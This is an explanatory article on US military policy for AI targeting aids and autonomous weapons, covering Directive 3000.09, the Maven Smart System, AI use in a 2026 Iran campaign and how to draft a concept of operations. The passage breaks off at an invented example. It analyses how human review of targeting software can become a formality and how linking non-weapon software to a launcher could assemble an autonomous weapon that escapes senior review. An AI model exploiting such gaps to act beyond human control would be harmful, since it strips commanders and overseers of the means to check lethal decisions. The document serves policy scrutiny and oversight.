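# US Military Policy and Concepts of Operations for AI Decision Aids and Autonomous Weapons

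## The institutions and documents behind US military policy on AI

United States military policy on artificial intelligence (AI) consists of the laws, orders, directives and field instructions that govern how the Department of Defense (DoD) develops, buys and uses AI in war. Most of it concerns AI decision aids and autonomous weapon systems. An AI decision aid is software that gathers, ranks or recommends options for a human decision-maker. One example is a program that picks out vehicles in drone video. An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator.

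The main policy on autonomous weapons is DoD Directive 3000.09, "Autonomy in Weapon Systems", which the department issued in 2012 and reissued in January 2023. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that US policy does not ban these weapons, contrary to a number of news reports. The directive requires that people keep "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and that three senior officials approve some weapons. How well those requirements hold depends on who can change them and whether the offices that check compliance have enough staff.

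### One department, two names

On 5 September 2025 President Donald Trump signed an executive order that gave the Department of Defense a secondary title, the Department of War. Officials may use it in correspondence, public communications, ceremonies and non-statutory documents within the executive branch, according to a White House factsheet quoted by Breaking Defense (2025). The legal name stayed the same because only Congress can change it. That name dates from a 1949 act, which followed President Harry Truman's effort to put the Army, Navy and Air Force under one department. Before that, a War Department had overseen the army almost since the country's founding (Michigan Public, 2025).

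In April 2026 the department asked Congress to write its new name, the Department of War, into law. The proposal would make almost 7,600 changes to federal law, The Washington Times (2026) reported, and the Congressional Budget Office had estimated that the renaming could cost more than $116 million. USAFacts' *Department of Defense or Department of War* reported that neither chamber had passed a renaming bill. In late November 2026, Vincent (2026) wrote in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that a formal change still needed an act of Congress. The same official can therefore appear as an Under Secretary of Defense in a statute and an Under Secretary of War in a memorandum, and older "DoD directives" have the same kind of authority as newer "DoW instructions".

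In September 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in correspondence, websites, reports and job titles. Vincent notes that the order does not change existing regulations or mark a technical milestone. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for hypothetical systems that exceed human-level intelligence.

### From statute to rules of engagement

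Rules about military AI form a hierarchy in which a lower document may add detail to a higher one but may not contradict it. The Department of War's *DoW Issuances Program* (2026) governs the middle levels, setting who signs each type of document, how long it may run and how many working days each stage should take. The other levels follow law and military custom, and their timings are looser.

| Document | Who signs it | Whom it binds | How fast it can change |
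|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | The President, after Congress passes it | The whole department, the Secretary included | Usually once a year |
| Presidential memorandum | The President | The agency heads it addresses | As soon as a President signs a new one |
| Secretary's policy memorandum, including some strategies | The Secretary or Deputy Secretary | The whole department | Days; no fixed process |
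| Directive | The Secretary or Deputy Secretary | The whole department | 160 working days to reissue, 98 to amend |
| Instruction | An under secretary or official of similar standing | The whole department, within that official's field | The same as a directive |
| Directive-type memorandum | The Secretary, the Deputy or a senior official | The whole department | 91 working days; lapses after two years unless extended |
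| Joint doctrine | The Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Commanders, who may depart from it in exceptional circumstances | A year or more |
| Concept of operations | The commander or service that will use the system | The force it describes | Weeks to months |
| Tactics, techniques and procedures | Service training centres and unit commanders | The units that use the system | Days to months |
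| Rules of engagement | The Secretary for the standing rules; commanders supplement them | Everyone in the operation | Hours, if need be |

Congress mostly works through the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual law that sets defence policy and authorises spending. Its recent provisions on autonomous weapons require disclosure by the Department of Defense. According to the Congressional Research Service, the department must notify the defence committees within 30 days of any change to Directive 3000.09, report yearly through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, and, since the act for fiscal year 2026, report any waiver under the directive. None of these requirements sets how much autonomy a weapon may have, which Congress has left to the department to decide.

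A President can intervene faster. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed on 5 June, is addressed to fifteen officials and requires the Secretary to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and then review it every year. It also rescinds the previous administration's memorandum on the subject. It applies only within existing law and available funds, and it gives nobody outside the government a right to enforce it in court.

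The 90-day order allowed less time than the department's own timetable. Ninety days from 5 June include about 62 working days. The Department of War allots 160 working days to reissuing a directive, or 192 if its lawyers do an optional early review, not counting time to write the first draft. Even a temporary directive-type memorandum takes 91. The rules allow an accelerated schedule when the President or Secretary makes a document a priority, so the department could have met the deadline, but only by shortening the stages in which other offices comment and lawyers check the text. An essay in Just Security still called the update pending in late July 2026. By early December, no replacement had appeared publicly, and the January 2023 text remained the published version.

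The 2023 directive is also too long under current rules, which cap a directive of this kind at 12 pages and bar procedures from it. It runs to 24 pages with its review guidelines, flow chart and glossary. Unless the office that enforces the format grants a waiver, a reissue would have to drop much of the current text, which would presumably move into an instruction or a manual (the type of document that holds detailed procedures). An under secretary can approve an instruction or manual without the Secretary's signature, so the text moved there would become somewhat easier to change.

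The Secretary or Deputy Secretary can also bypass the usual rounds of comment by issuing a policy memorandum. The Department of War posts unclassified memoranda on a website that only holders of a departmental access card can open. Some of the most important texts on military AI began as memoranda, including the AI ethical principles the department adopted in February 2020 and its current AI strategy, which the Secretary issued in January 2026. The strategy calls for an "AI first" force and sets new timelines for development, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress.

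The department also issues narrower guidance. Its Chief Information Officer signed procedures for AI-assisted software development on 31 August 2026, and they took effect eight days later (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*).

Troops work from lower-level documents. Joint doctrine describes how the services fight together. A concept of operations (CONOPS) sets out who will use a system or force, for what purpose, in what steps and within what limits. Tactics, techniques and procedures (TTPs) are the detailed instructions a unit trains on, and rules of engagement are orders on when and how troops may use force. A subordinate commander may tighten these rules but needs permission from above to loosen them.

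The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) has the military services and other bodies that develop these weapons write the employment concepts, doctrine, and tactics, techniques and procedures for using them. These documents set out what a phrase like "appropriate levels of human judgment" means in practice, such as whether an operator must look at live video before a strike. Outsiders rarely see them, and many are classified.

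### The offices and what they do

The Under Secretary of Defense for Policy is responsible for Directive 3000.09. That office originated the directive, issues guidance on it and receives requests for approval. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering oversees standards for testing during development and minimum thresholds of risk and reliability. This official also helps review a new autonomous weapon before formal development begins. The Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment, whose office handles buying and upkeep, takes over that role in the review before fielding. The Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-ranking military officer, takes part in both reviews. The Joint Staff supports the Vice Chairman and the Chairman, who is the President's chief military adviser and does not command troops.

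The General Counsel advises on legal questions and coordinates on the legal review of each weapon. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation judges whether a weapon works in realistic conditions, with an enemy trying to defeat it, and approves the test plans of the largest programmes. In May 2025 Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth ordered the Director's office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior executive.

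The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funds speculative research, including research on how far people should trust machines with decisions. It does not set department policy or field weapons. The military services (the Army, Navy, Air Force, Marine Corps and Space Force) recruit, train and equip forces. The combatant commands, each responsible for a region or a function such as special operations, conduct operations with those forces.

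The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO), the office with the most AI expertise, has also been moved around the most. The department created it in December 2021 as principal adviser to the Secretary on data and AI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. The CDAO reported to the Deputy Secretary until a memorandum of 14 August 2025 placed the office under Research and Engineering, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025). On 13 November 2026 it became the Super Intelligence Office, according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026), which relayed the department's announcement. Directive 3000.09 assigns the CDAO to monitor AI in weapons and advise the Secretary on it. The official with that job now works for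 one of the officials who approve such weapons for development, which makes it at least awkward to object.

GAO found that the office's Responsible AI Division, which promotes testing and adherence to the ethical principles, had filled only three of its ten authorised posts as of February 2026. Oliverio (2026) reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* that, according to the same audit, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan for responsible AI were still incomplete in April. The council for settling such issues across the department did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials told GAO that other work, including guidance on generative AI, had got in the way.

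Since the renaming, the office's website has listed only its head, Cameron Stanley, and his deputy. Vincent could not get the department to say who runs the Maven Smart System, its main AI platform for command and intelligence. A single anonymous source told her that the programme's director had left that post and suggested that several other senior roles were empty. The department did not dispute this account.

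Hegseth has also been reorganizing how the military manages drones. In July 2026, Williams (2026) reported in *Under new management* that a Hegseth memo had created a single portfolio manager for unmanned systems. On 30 September, Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the twelfth combatant command, according to Peniston (2026) in *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*. Two weeks later, Myers and Tucker (2026) reported in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* that each service would set up a component of it.

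The Autonomous Warfare Command does not exist yet. A memo of 30 November sets deadlines of 7 January 2027 for nominating a commander and 1 October 2027 for a first operating capability. Hegseth wants the command to have "service-like authorities", which would give one organization some responsibility for both equipping forces and fighting. Vincent (2026) notes in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that a new combatant command requires a statute. But the memo provides that, if Congress does not act, the Secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". It is unclear how much of a command Hegseth could set up that way.

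### The targeting cycle

The targeting cycle runs from setting objectives and finding a target to striking it and assessing the result. Joint doctrine divides it into six phases. To see where AI enters the cycle, suppose an enemy's truck-mounted rocket launcher keeps firing at an airfield and then driving off.

The commander first sets the objective of stopping the rocket fire within two days while sparing a nearby village. In the second phase, analysts look for the launcher, and software can advise them. GAO says Maven automatically detects and identifies objects in imagery and video and directs analysts to unusual activity. It might flag six trucks and rank them by how closely they resemble a launcher. A person still has to establish that the top candidate isn't a logging truck and that the law of war permits an attack on it.

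The third phase matches weapons to the target. Software can again help by comparing the available missiles and aircraft and estimating the damage each would do to the village. In the fourth phase, the commander decides and assigns a unit. The Congressional Research Service reports that the department's strategy documents keep military leaders responsible for that decision, though by then software has twice helped filter the list the commander chooses from.

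The fifth phase is the mission itself, when a weapon can act. The launcher has moved, so the unit has to find it again, track it and strike. If an operator picks out the launcher and fires a missile that steers itself to the target, the weapon is semi-autonomous, because a person selected the target. The unit could instead send a loitering munition, a drone that circles over an area and dives on what it finds, programmed to hit any launcher it recognises in a certain valley. This munition is autonomous because it selects the target itself. It is also operator-supervised if an operator can watch and halt the attack.

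The image-recognition software in the munition could be much the same as the software that flagged the trucks in the second phase, but Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 covers the munition and excludes systems that are not weapon systems. The directive requires the munition to finish its attack within the time and area its commander and operator intended, or else break off or ask the operator for further input.

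In the last phase the unit assesses the result. Software can compare images from before and after the strike and estimate whether the launcher still works. If it does, or if the burning vehicle turns out to have been a decoy, the commander has to decide whether to start again.

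## What counts as an AI decision aid, and which rules cover it

In the rocket-launcher example, the software that advised people was a decision aid, although much the same model could have steered the munition. Systems are therefore better classified by what their software produces and who acts on it than by the model they use.

The most basic output is a fused picture, a single map that combines radar tracks, satellite images and unit reports without offering advice. An alert points out something on the map, such as a vehicle that was not there yesterday. A ranked list puts possible targets in order, and a recommended action selects one and may also suggest a weapon to use on it. After an alert, the commander still has to work out whether the vehicle matters, but a recommended strike leaves little to do except approve or reject it. A ranked list can also exclude targets in practice, because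 people don't look at those far down the list.

An algorithm that decides differs from a decision aid because its output takes effect without anyone's approval, as when a program reassigns a surveillance drone by itself. A weapon that selects targets combines such an algorithm with a warhead. In June 2026, Ross Coffman, a retired lieutenant general, described one to Task & Purpose reporter Schogol that fires automatically when a sensor detects movement. Coffman said that US adversaries were developing such weapons and that the US military was not using AI to replace people.

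A single product can be a decision aid in some of its functions and something more in others. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026), in *Beyond Targeting*, found no single clean definition of a decision-support system in the literature and instead proposed six functions: it takes in data, generates insights for particular users, lets them build their own displays, automates steps in carrying out a decision, shares a common body of knowledge and connects directly to existing systems. The automated steps include writing target assignments and sending them to units, which is execution rather than advice.

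### The exclusion in the directive

Paragraph 1.1.b of Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 lists seven things outside the directive's scope, including unarmed platforms, cyberspace capabilities and autonomous or semi-autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems". The directive refers readers to the department's dictionary for the meaning of "weapon system". The dictionary has long defined it as one or more weapons plus the related equipment, services and personnel they need to be self-sufficient. A headquarters program that sends an officer a list of trucks does not obviously fit that definition, although "related equipment" could be read broadly.

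Oddly, the directive does cover the same work when a weapon's own software does it. Its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon system includes weapons that cue potential targets to operators and prioritize selected targets. The directive's rules on testing, interfaces and training therefore apply to such software when it is part of a launcher, but probably not when it runs on a separate system at headquarters and nominates the same targets to the same officer.

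The House Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defence bill would have the Pentagon extend the directive to AI that would "support, recommend, or materially influence operational decisions" about force. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, called that a "big change", which suggests that the directive does not already cover these tools.

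### Maven Smart System

The best-documented American example is the Maven Smart System, built on Palantir software. It grew out of a team that Deputy Secretary Robert Work set up in a 2017 memo to bring AI into military operations. The Army's 18th Airborne Corps then developed it for targeting through the Scarlet Dragon exercises. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), traces that history. Every combatant command was already using Maven by March 2026, when Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg moved to make it a programme of record, which gives it a stable budget (Bloomberg, *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven*, 2026).

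According to the reporter Katrina Manson in GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), the system takes in more than 179 data feeds, including commercial and military satellite images. Al Jazeera's *Can AI systems make moral decisions in war?* also lists radio emissions, social media posts that analysts can place on a map, and reports from units in the field.

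Users can choose which computer-vision algorithms search the imagery. At least 21 companies had contributed to the system by 2024. Developers revised it in 90-day cycles, each tied to an exercise. Soldiers told Probasco's team that they had once noticed an algorithm getting worse as the weather changed and had worked with the developers to improve it. Frequent revision makes such repairs possible, but it also means that a test result applies only to the version tested. Claude, a language model from Anthropic, later let operators question the system in ordinary language. The department and Anthropic have since fallen out over limits on the model's use.

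An analyst sees images with possible targets highlighted, and a map showing targets and friendly forces. The display and its underlying data vary with the user's role and security clearance. Once someone identifies a target, it becomes a digital record that moves through the stages of find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Al Jazeera reports that the record contains coordinates, intelligence sources, risk assessments and legal sign-offs, and that software proposes a weapon based on distance and suitability.

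People give approval at several points. In the exercises, staff identified and located potential targets, narrowed them to lawful ones, set priorities and assigned them to firing units. The system carried each strike request up the chain of command and later stored the damage assessment. By the time a commander approves a strike, several people and several algorithms have shaped the record on the screen. Probasco withheld the finer details because the system is in operational use. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the commander sees an algorithm's confidence level or the potential targets it did not select.

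### Twenty people and two thousand

The most quoted figure about Maven, that 20 people now do the work of 2,000, comes from Probasco's study, which relied on interviews rather than an experiment. Between June 2023 and February 2024, the researchers spoke to current and former members of the corps, Pentagon officials and contractors, and they watched one development exercise. They reported that the corps's targeting cell of about 20 people had matched the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. That earlier cell "benefitted from" more than 2,000 staff.

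Nobody tested the two cells side by side. The 2003 staff were fighting a war, while the corps was shooting at practice targets and had sensors and communications that had improved over two decades. It is also unclear whether all 2,000 people did work that Maven replaces. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco put the comparison more simply in 2026, writing that 20 people had accomplished targeting work that once required 2,000. The study is decent evidence that Maven saves a lot of labour, but it can't support a precise ratio of a hundred to one.

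Army leaders also hope that firing units will make 1,000 good decisions an hour, counting decisions to dismiss a target. If a cell of 20 people shared the work equally, with one person on each decision, each would have 72 seconds per target. In 2024 the trade publication C4ISRNET reported, citing an officer in the 18th Airborne Corps, that the corps could pass a target along in under a minute. Brigadier General John Cogbill, the corps' deputy commander, gave the system as a whole a "C", according to AFCEA's *18th Airborne Corps’ 'Tricky' AI Journey*.

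Kane and Chaudhry (2026) report in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that, in the corps' own evaluations, Maven correctly identified objects 60 percent of the time as of 2024, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. They found no more recent public figure, and the software has surely changed since. The evaluations also compare the software with analysts working without it, whereas units use the two together. It would be more useful to know how often analysts using Maven are right, and how their accuracy changes when they have a minute instead of an hour.

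### AI in the Iran war

The United States began striking Iran at the end of February 2026 in Operation Epic Fury. US Central Command, which ran the campaign, confirmed that it was using a range of AI tools to manage data. American forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 2,000 within about a week, according to Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of the command, said the assault was nearly "double the scale" of the opening of the 2003 Iraq war.

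The AI's contribution is less certain. Kane and Chaudhry write that the command used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence institute RUSI, is more cautious and attributes its account of Claude's role to press reports. Military planners often keep target lists years before a possible war, and the published totals do not separate targets that software found from those that analysts had already listed and software only sorted.

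Manson reports that Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before it had language models and 5,000 afterwards. The campaign reached 13,000 strikes in 38 days, or about 340 a day. Targets processed and strikes flown are different units, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that the software did not limit the pace. Aircraft, munitions and the people checking targets are more likely limits, and checking is the easiest of these to rush.

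Kane and Chaudhry report that an American strike hit an Iranian school and killed 156 people, including 120 children. They write that the evidence so far points to outdated intelligence and disconnected databases rather than a discrete AI error. The case is still relevant to decision aids, because a tool that draws on old records can make them look current and convincing.

### Does the exclusion make sense?

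Officials and other defenders of these tools tend to make their argument in parts. The combined argument is that a person decides to use force and answers for that decision, so the ordinary law of targeting is enough. On this view, special rules for the software would add little besides paperwork.

Cooper has said, "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". A defence official told Bloomberg much the same about the department's AI tools, according to *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026). But human approval can become a formality. Kane and Chaudhry cite a +972 Magazine investigation into Lavender, an Israeli system that flagged some 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants. According to the investigation, officers put the system's error rate at about 10 percent, and reviewers spent about 20 seconds on each decision. The Israeli military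 disputes parts of that account, which is not evidence of how American officers behave. However, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses raised the same worry about US targeting before Congress in September 2026.

Clark has a different and possibly more serious worry. Conventional planning involves many people with different expertise, who check one another. If 20 people replace a much larger staff, some of those who leave might have noticed that a building had become a school. The commander still makes the decision, but fewer people can object beforehand.

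The law is fairly clear that responsibility rests with a person, however much is automated. The laws of armed conflict "require us to blame the person", one specialist told Fortune (2026). The Cove, an Australian Army website, describes an officer who has ninety seconds to act on a recommendation from a system that the officer did not build or review and cannot fully audit. The officer remains responsible, but the law judges commanders on the information reasonably available to them at the time, so one who relied in good faith on an approved system may have a sound defence. The people who chose the system's training data or set its alert threshold are even less likely to be blamed, so legal responsibility may do little to make anyone more careful.

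The claim that ordinary targeting law suffices is the weakest part of the argument. The department's joint doctrine requires positive identification of a target, an estimate of harm to civilians and a legal review before a commander approves a strike. Those steps are demanding, but they apply to one strike at a time. A tool that is wrong in one case out of ten may look fine in each file, and the pattern appears only when someone tests the tool across hundreds of cases. The directive requires such testing for weapons. *Designing Lawful Military AI*, from the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, makes the related point that Lavender could in principle pass a legal review for new weapons, because the difficulty comes less from its design than from the speed and volume at which people use it.

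Not every planning tool needs the signatures of three senior officials. William Bender, a retired Air Force lieutenant general, supports oversight by Congress but told Air & Space Forces Magazine that controls should not constrain AI unnecessarily. A shared map should not need the same review as a missile, but it is much harder to justify approving a ranked list of people or buildings to attack without close scrutiny.

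### Direct links to weapons, and AI agents

Suppose an officer approves a strike on one truck and the software sends the truck's coordinates to a launcher, with nobody retyping them. The Army practised something close to this in a 2025 Scarlet Dragon exercise. According to an account reposted by Talk Technology (2025), an artillery brigade received targeting data through Maven while it trained to load a rocket launcher onto a transport aircraft and deploy it. It is unclear from the account whether the data went directly into the launcher's fire-control computer.

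Because a person chose the truck, linking the software directly to the launcher would create at most a semi-autonomous weapon system, which needs no senior review. Treating the software as part of the weapon would still trigger the directive's requirements for realistic testing, a clear interface and trained operators. Those requirements seem worth having, since a wrong position could now reach the launcher without anybody reading it first.

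The answer changes if, instead of a truck, the officer approves a rule such as "strike any launcher in this valley that the software scores above 90 percent". Under the directive, a general class of targets is not a "specific target group", so the operator has not selected the targets. The software selects them and the launcher engages them, so together they behave like an autonomous weapon system. A developer could argue that the software is a separate, non-weapon system and that the launcher only fires where people have authorised it to fire. The directive does not clearly rule out this reading, which would let a unit build an autonomous weapon from parts that each avoid senior review.

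AI agents, programs that pursue a goal through a series of actions and choose each step as they go, are harder to classify. The company Scale AI uses the phrase "agentic warfare" for systems that plan, test and carry out multi-step actions. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* finds no clear place for agents in the directive. Department personnel deployed hundreds of thousands of agents on the GenAI.mil platform within five months of its launch, according to a department statement relayed by Fudan University. Most of these agents presumably do office work.

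An agent might be given the job of finding the rocket launcher and preparing a strike. It redirects a surveillance drone, requests satellite images, selects a truck as the target, chooses a missile and drafts the order, then waits for the commander to decide whether to use force. The directive covers none of the agent's steps, because the drone is unarmed and the analysis is not a weapon. The agent is formally a decision aid, since a person makes the decision to use force. But the agent has already made several decisions itself, including where not to look. If the drone left the village to follow the truck, nobody may have seen people gathering near the aim point.

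An agent that sends the order itself is easier to classify, because the agent and the missile then select and engage a target without further intervention. Classification is harder when a commander approves a plan with branches, such as one to strike the next most likely truck if the first proves to be a decoy. The commander has arguably selected the second truck if the plan already identifies it, but has only approved a search if the agent has yet to find it.

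### The rules that do apply

Other rules still apply to decision aids outside the directive. The law of war binds anyone who uses one in an attack, and the department has a separate instruction on reducing harm to civilians. Its AI Ethical Principles cover all kinds of AI, and the Deputy Secretary told the department in a 2021 memorandum to put them into practice.

The fullest guidance is the 2022 Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway, the plan with 64 tasks that GAO found only partly complete. In November 2023 the CDAO added a voluntary Responsible AI Toolkit, which guides project teams through questions about risk from design to retirement and records their answers. The strategy has more force for autonomous weapons that use AI and need senior review, because three officials must verify that the AI's use will be consistent with the strategy before the weapon is fielded. The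 directive requires no such check for a tool like Maven.

The published directive still cites the Responsible AI strategy, but the department has few staff to carry it out. Kane and Chaudhry report that the Responsible AI office began building clearer testing processes in spring 2026, then lost people to a resignation buyout and a return-to-office order. The department's January 2026 AI strategy called for adopting the most advanced models within 30 days of release. It also created a Barrier Removal Board that can waive any testing requirement not set by statute, including those in the Responsible AI strategy and toolkit.

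Congress authorised a testing sandbox, an evaluation team and a governance subcommittee in the defence act for fiscal year 2026. According to Kane and Chaudhry, none of the three existed by August, though all their deadlines had passed. NSPM-11 made assurance, meaning confidence that AI is reliable and controllable, one of its four pillars, but it did not name an office or direct any money to provide it.

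In April 2026 the department also approved a new version of its joint targeting doctrine but did not release it. Bloomberg reported on the text on 25 June. The 2018 edition remains the only public one. *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?* (Wondrasek, 2026) reports that the new text anticipates "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", a step beyond current systems in which a person starts each action. The new text also warns about "over-reliance on AI output without human oversight". A Joint Staff representative told Bloomberg that the revision had taken several years and drew on lessons from past operations.

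The quoted phrase about initiating actions does not go as far as Wondrasek's conclusion that it ends the assumption that a human always pulls the trigger. Amoussou's summary of the same report describes AI starting certain steps of the targeting process under human supervision, and a step could be as minor as requesting another satellite image. Even if the action were a strike, Directive 3000.09 would still apply to the weapon, because joint doctrine may not contradict a directive.

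## What a concept of operations is and how one is written for a decision aid

In the rocket-launcher example, a person had to confirm that a flagged truck was a launcher before the commander could approve a strike. Somebody had to decide beforehand who would check, how long the check could take and what to do if the software failed. Those decisions belong in a concept of operations, a term American officers use for two different documents.

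In joint doctrine, a concept of operations is the part of a plan or order that briefly describes, in words or graphics, what a commander intends to accomplish and how the force will do it with the resources available. It covers one operation and lapses when that operation ends. In acquisition, the process of developing and buying equipment, a concept of operations covers a system, often one not yet built. It describes who will use the system, where, how often and alongside what other equipment, so that engineers know what to build and testers know what to try. Directive 3000.09 also uses the terms "employment concepts" and "concept of employment" without defining them.

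A decision aid needs both a concept of operations for the system and a commander's concept for the particular operation. The first can specify that an analyst checks every vehicle the software flags, but only the second can specify that four analysts will do the checking this week and that a particular village is off limits. Without the first, the commander has to guess what the tool can do.

Three other kinds of document cover related topics. The table shows how each might treat the same hypothetical tool, which searches drone images for rocket launchers.

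| Document | What it settles | Invented entry for the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | What the developer must deliver | The tool finds at least 90 percent of launchers in daylight |
| Concept of operations | Who uses the tool, for what and within what limits | An analyst checks each flagged vehicle against live video before it goes to the commander |
| Tactics, techniques and procedures | How a trained person does each task | Compare the vehicle with images from the last three drone passes |
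| Rules of engagement | When troops may use force | Only the division commander may approve a strike within 500 metres of a hospital |

A tool can meet its requirement and still be useless for the mission, for instance if the enemy moves launchers only at night. The rules of engagement stay the same regardless of the confidence score the software assigns when it identifies a truck.

### The Air Force's planning experiments

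In 2025 the Air Force ran three short experiments in Las Vegas on AI tools for battle managers, the people who direct aircraft and other forces during a fight. The experiments, called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), show what goes wrong when people start working with such tools. Anyone writing a concept of operations has to anticipate these problems.

Seven software teams, six of them from industry, took part in DASH 2 in July. They watched crews work without AI, then had two weeks to build tools that would choose the best available weapon for a target. Major General Robert Claude told reporters that staff had produced three plans in about 16 minutes and the AI had produced ten in roughly eight seconds, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). But some of the AI's plans would not have worked because of subtle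 errors, along the lines of picking the wrong kind of sensor for the weather. Claude said that people would have to check the plans for the foreseeable future and that a system for real use would need more than two weeks of coding.

The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) put the software's accuracy on par with human performance, which may be a low standard. In DASH 3, where American, Canadian and British operators drew up full courses of action, people took about 19 minutes, and only 48 percent of their options were viable and tactically valid. The best AI tools took under a minute, and 97 percent of their options met that standard, as Henley of the Air Force reported in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*.

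That comparison favors the software because it sets the best tools against typical human performance. Richards and Arrington (2026) add in *The Machine Staff* that the 97 percent figure came from a single vendor, which had cleaned up the spreadsheets and translated the narrative material before its software received the problem. DASH 3 was also not a good test of the weather errors from DASH 2. The simulation could not fully include weather, so the organisers introduced its effects by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed.

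### Writing the document

Directive 3000.09 does not require a concept of operations for a decision aid, but a headquarters that writes one can borrow from the directive's requirements for weapons. Suppose a division is about to start using the launcher-finding tool from the table.

A concept of operations starts with the mission and the users. "Support targeting" is too broad a mission because almost any use would fit. "Find truck-mounted rocket launchers within range of the airfield" gives testers something to measure and gives an analyst grounds to object if someone wants to use the tool to look for fuel trucks. The users' expertise also matters. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part in DASH 3, told Henley that some of the AI's outputs were "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point. An experienced battle manager can complete such an output, but a newcomer may not notice that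 anything is missing.

The concept of operations then lists permitted and forbidden uses. The division might let staff use the tool to rank vehicles but forbid them to treat its output as positive identification or to use it to look for individual people. The most useful prohibitions concern mistakes that seem reasonable at the time. For instance, an analyst in a hurry could easily take a low score to mean that a vehicle is civilian, when it means only that the vehicle does not look much like a launcher.

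For data sources, the author lists the feeds the tool may use, the maximum age of each and the people who prepare them. In DASH 3, vendors were on hand to tidy the spreadsheets, and a headquarters without that help may get much worse results. Colonel John Ohlund, who led the Air Force team, said it had seen no hallucinations (incorrect or irrelevant outputs) during DASH 3, but he warned that language models may not have learned military jargon and acronyms. The age limits should cover maps of schools and hospitals as well as drone video, because outdated intelligence appears to have contributed to the strike on the Iranian school.

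The writer of a concept of operations has to specify who approves what, not just promise that a human will decide. For example, one person may confirm that a truck is a launcher, another that the law permits an attack, and a third that the attack is worth a missile. The writer also has to name who may change the tool's alert threshold or install a new version, since either change alters what everyone else sees.

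A decision aid can produce more options than an officer has time to review before approving one. In DASH 2, two vendors each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. An officer who spent one minute on each option would need five hours for a single problem. In practice the software will have to discard most of its own options, so the concept of operations should set how many reach the officer, how the software chooses which to discard, and whether the officer can see the discarded ones. The same questions arise for Agent Network, which the department launched in June 2026. According to Richards and Arrington, it scans intelligence continuously and gives commanders options within seconds, but leaves target selection to human judgment.

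A concept of operations should set both a minimum and a maximum time for reviewing a nomination. The minimum protects the analyst's check from pressure to hurry, and the maximum stops a commander from acting on a truck that drove off forty minutes ago. A nomination that nobody reviews in time should lapse, so that it isn't approved by default when staff are busy.

The fallback plan has to cover at least three failures: the tool loses a data feed, it stops altogether, or it keeps running and gives wrong answers. The last is the most dangerous because nothing alerts the staff. The usual remedy is to go back to working by hand, which requires enough people who still know how. Richards and Arrington favour smaller staffs but warn that spare people help a headquarters survive a cut network or the loss of a section chief. If a division has shrunk its targeting cell because the tool works, it may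 have too few people left to do the work by hand. The Senate Armed Services Committee's defence bill for 2027 would require an assessment of how AI affects the retention of essential military skills.

Training should therefore include days without the tool and days when instructors plant errors, preferably subtle ones like those in DASH 2, because analysts who have only seen the software succeed have had no practice catching its errors. For weapons, the Department of Defense's directive requires the services to certify that operators have learned a system's capabilities, doctrine and procedures. The division could set the same condition for anyone who reviews the tool's nominations.

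For each nomination, the division would want to record the software version, the threshold, the images on the analyst's screen, the time the analyst spent and the reason for the decision. These records are easy to keep at the time but hard to reconstruct later. They should include rejected nominations, because without them nobody can work out how often the tool is wrong.

Finally, the author lists the events that trigger a new test. The directive's list for weapons is a sensible start, covering changes in the operating environment, the data inputs or the way people use the system. A new software version should also trigger a test, even when the change looks minor. In DASH 2, adjusting one algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 percent to more than 90, and a bad adjustment could presumably do as much harm. A later section covers the directive's formal testing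 requirements for weapons, which are stricter.

### An invented example: 189 nominations a day

The following figures are invented, but the arithmetic applies to any tool that searches for something rare. The division's tool screens 10,000 objects a day, of which 100 are lawful targets. It finds 90 percent of the targets and wrongly flags 1 percent of the other objects.

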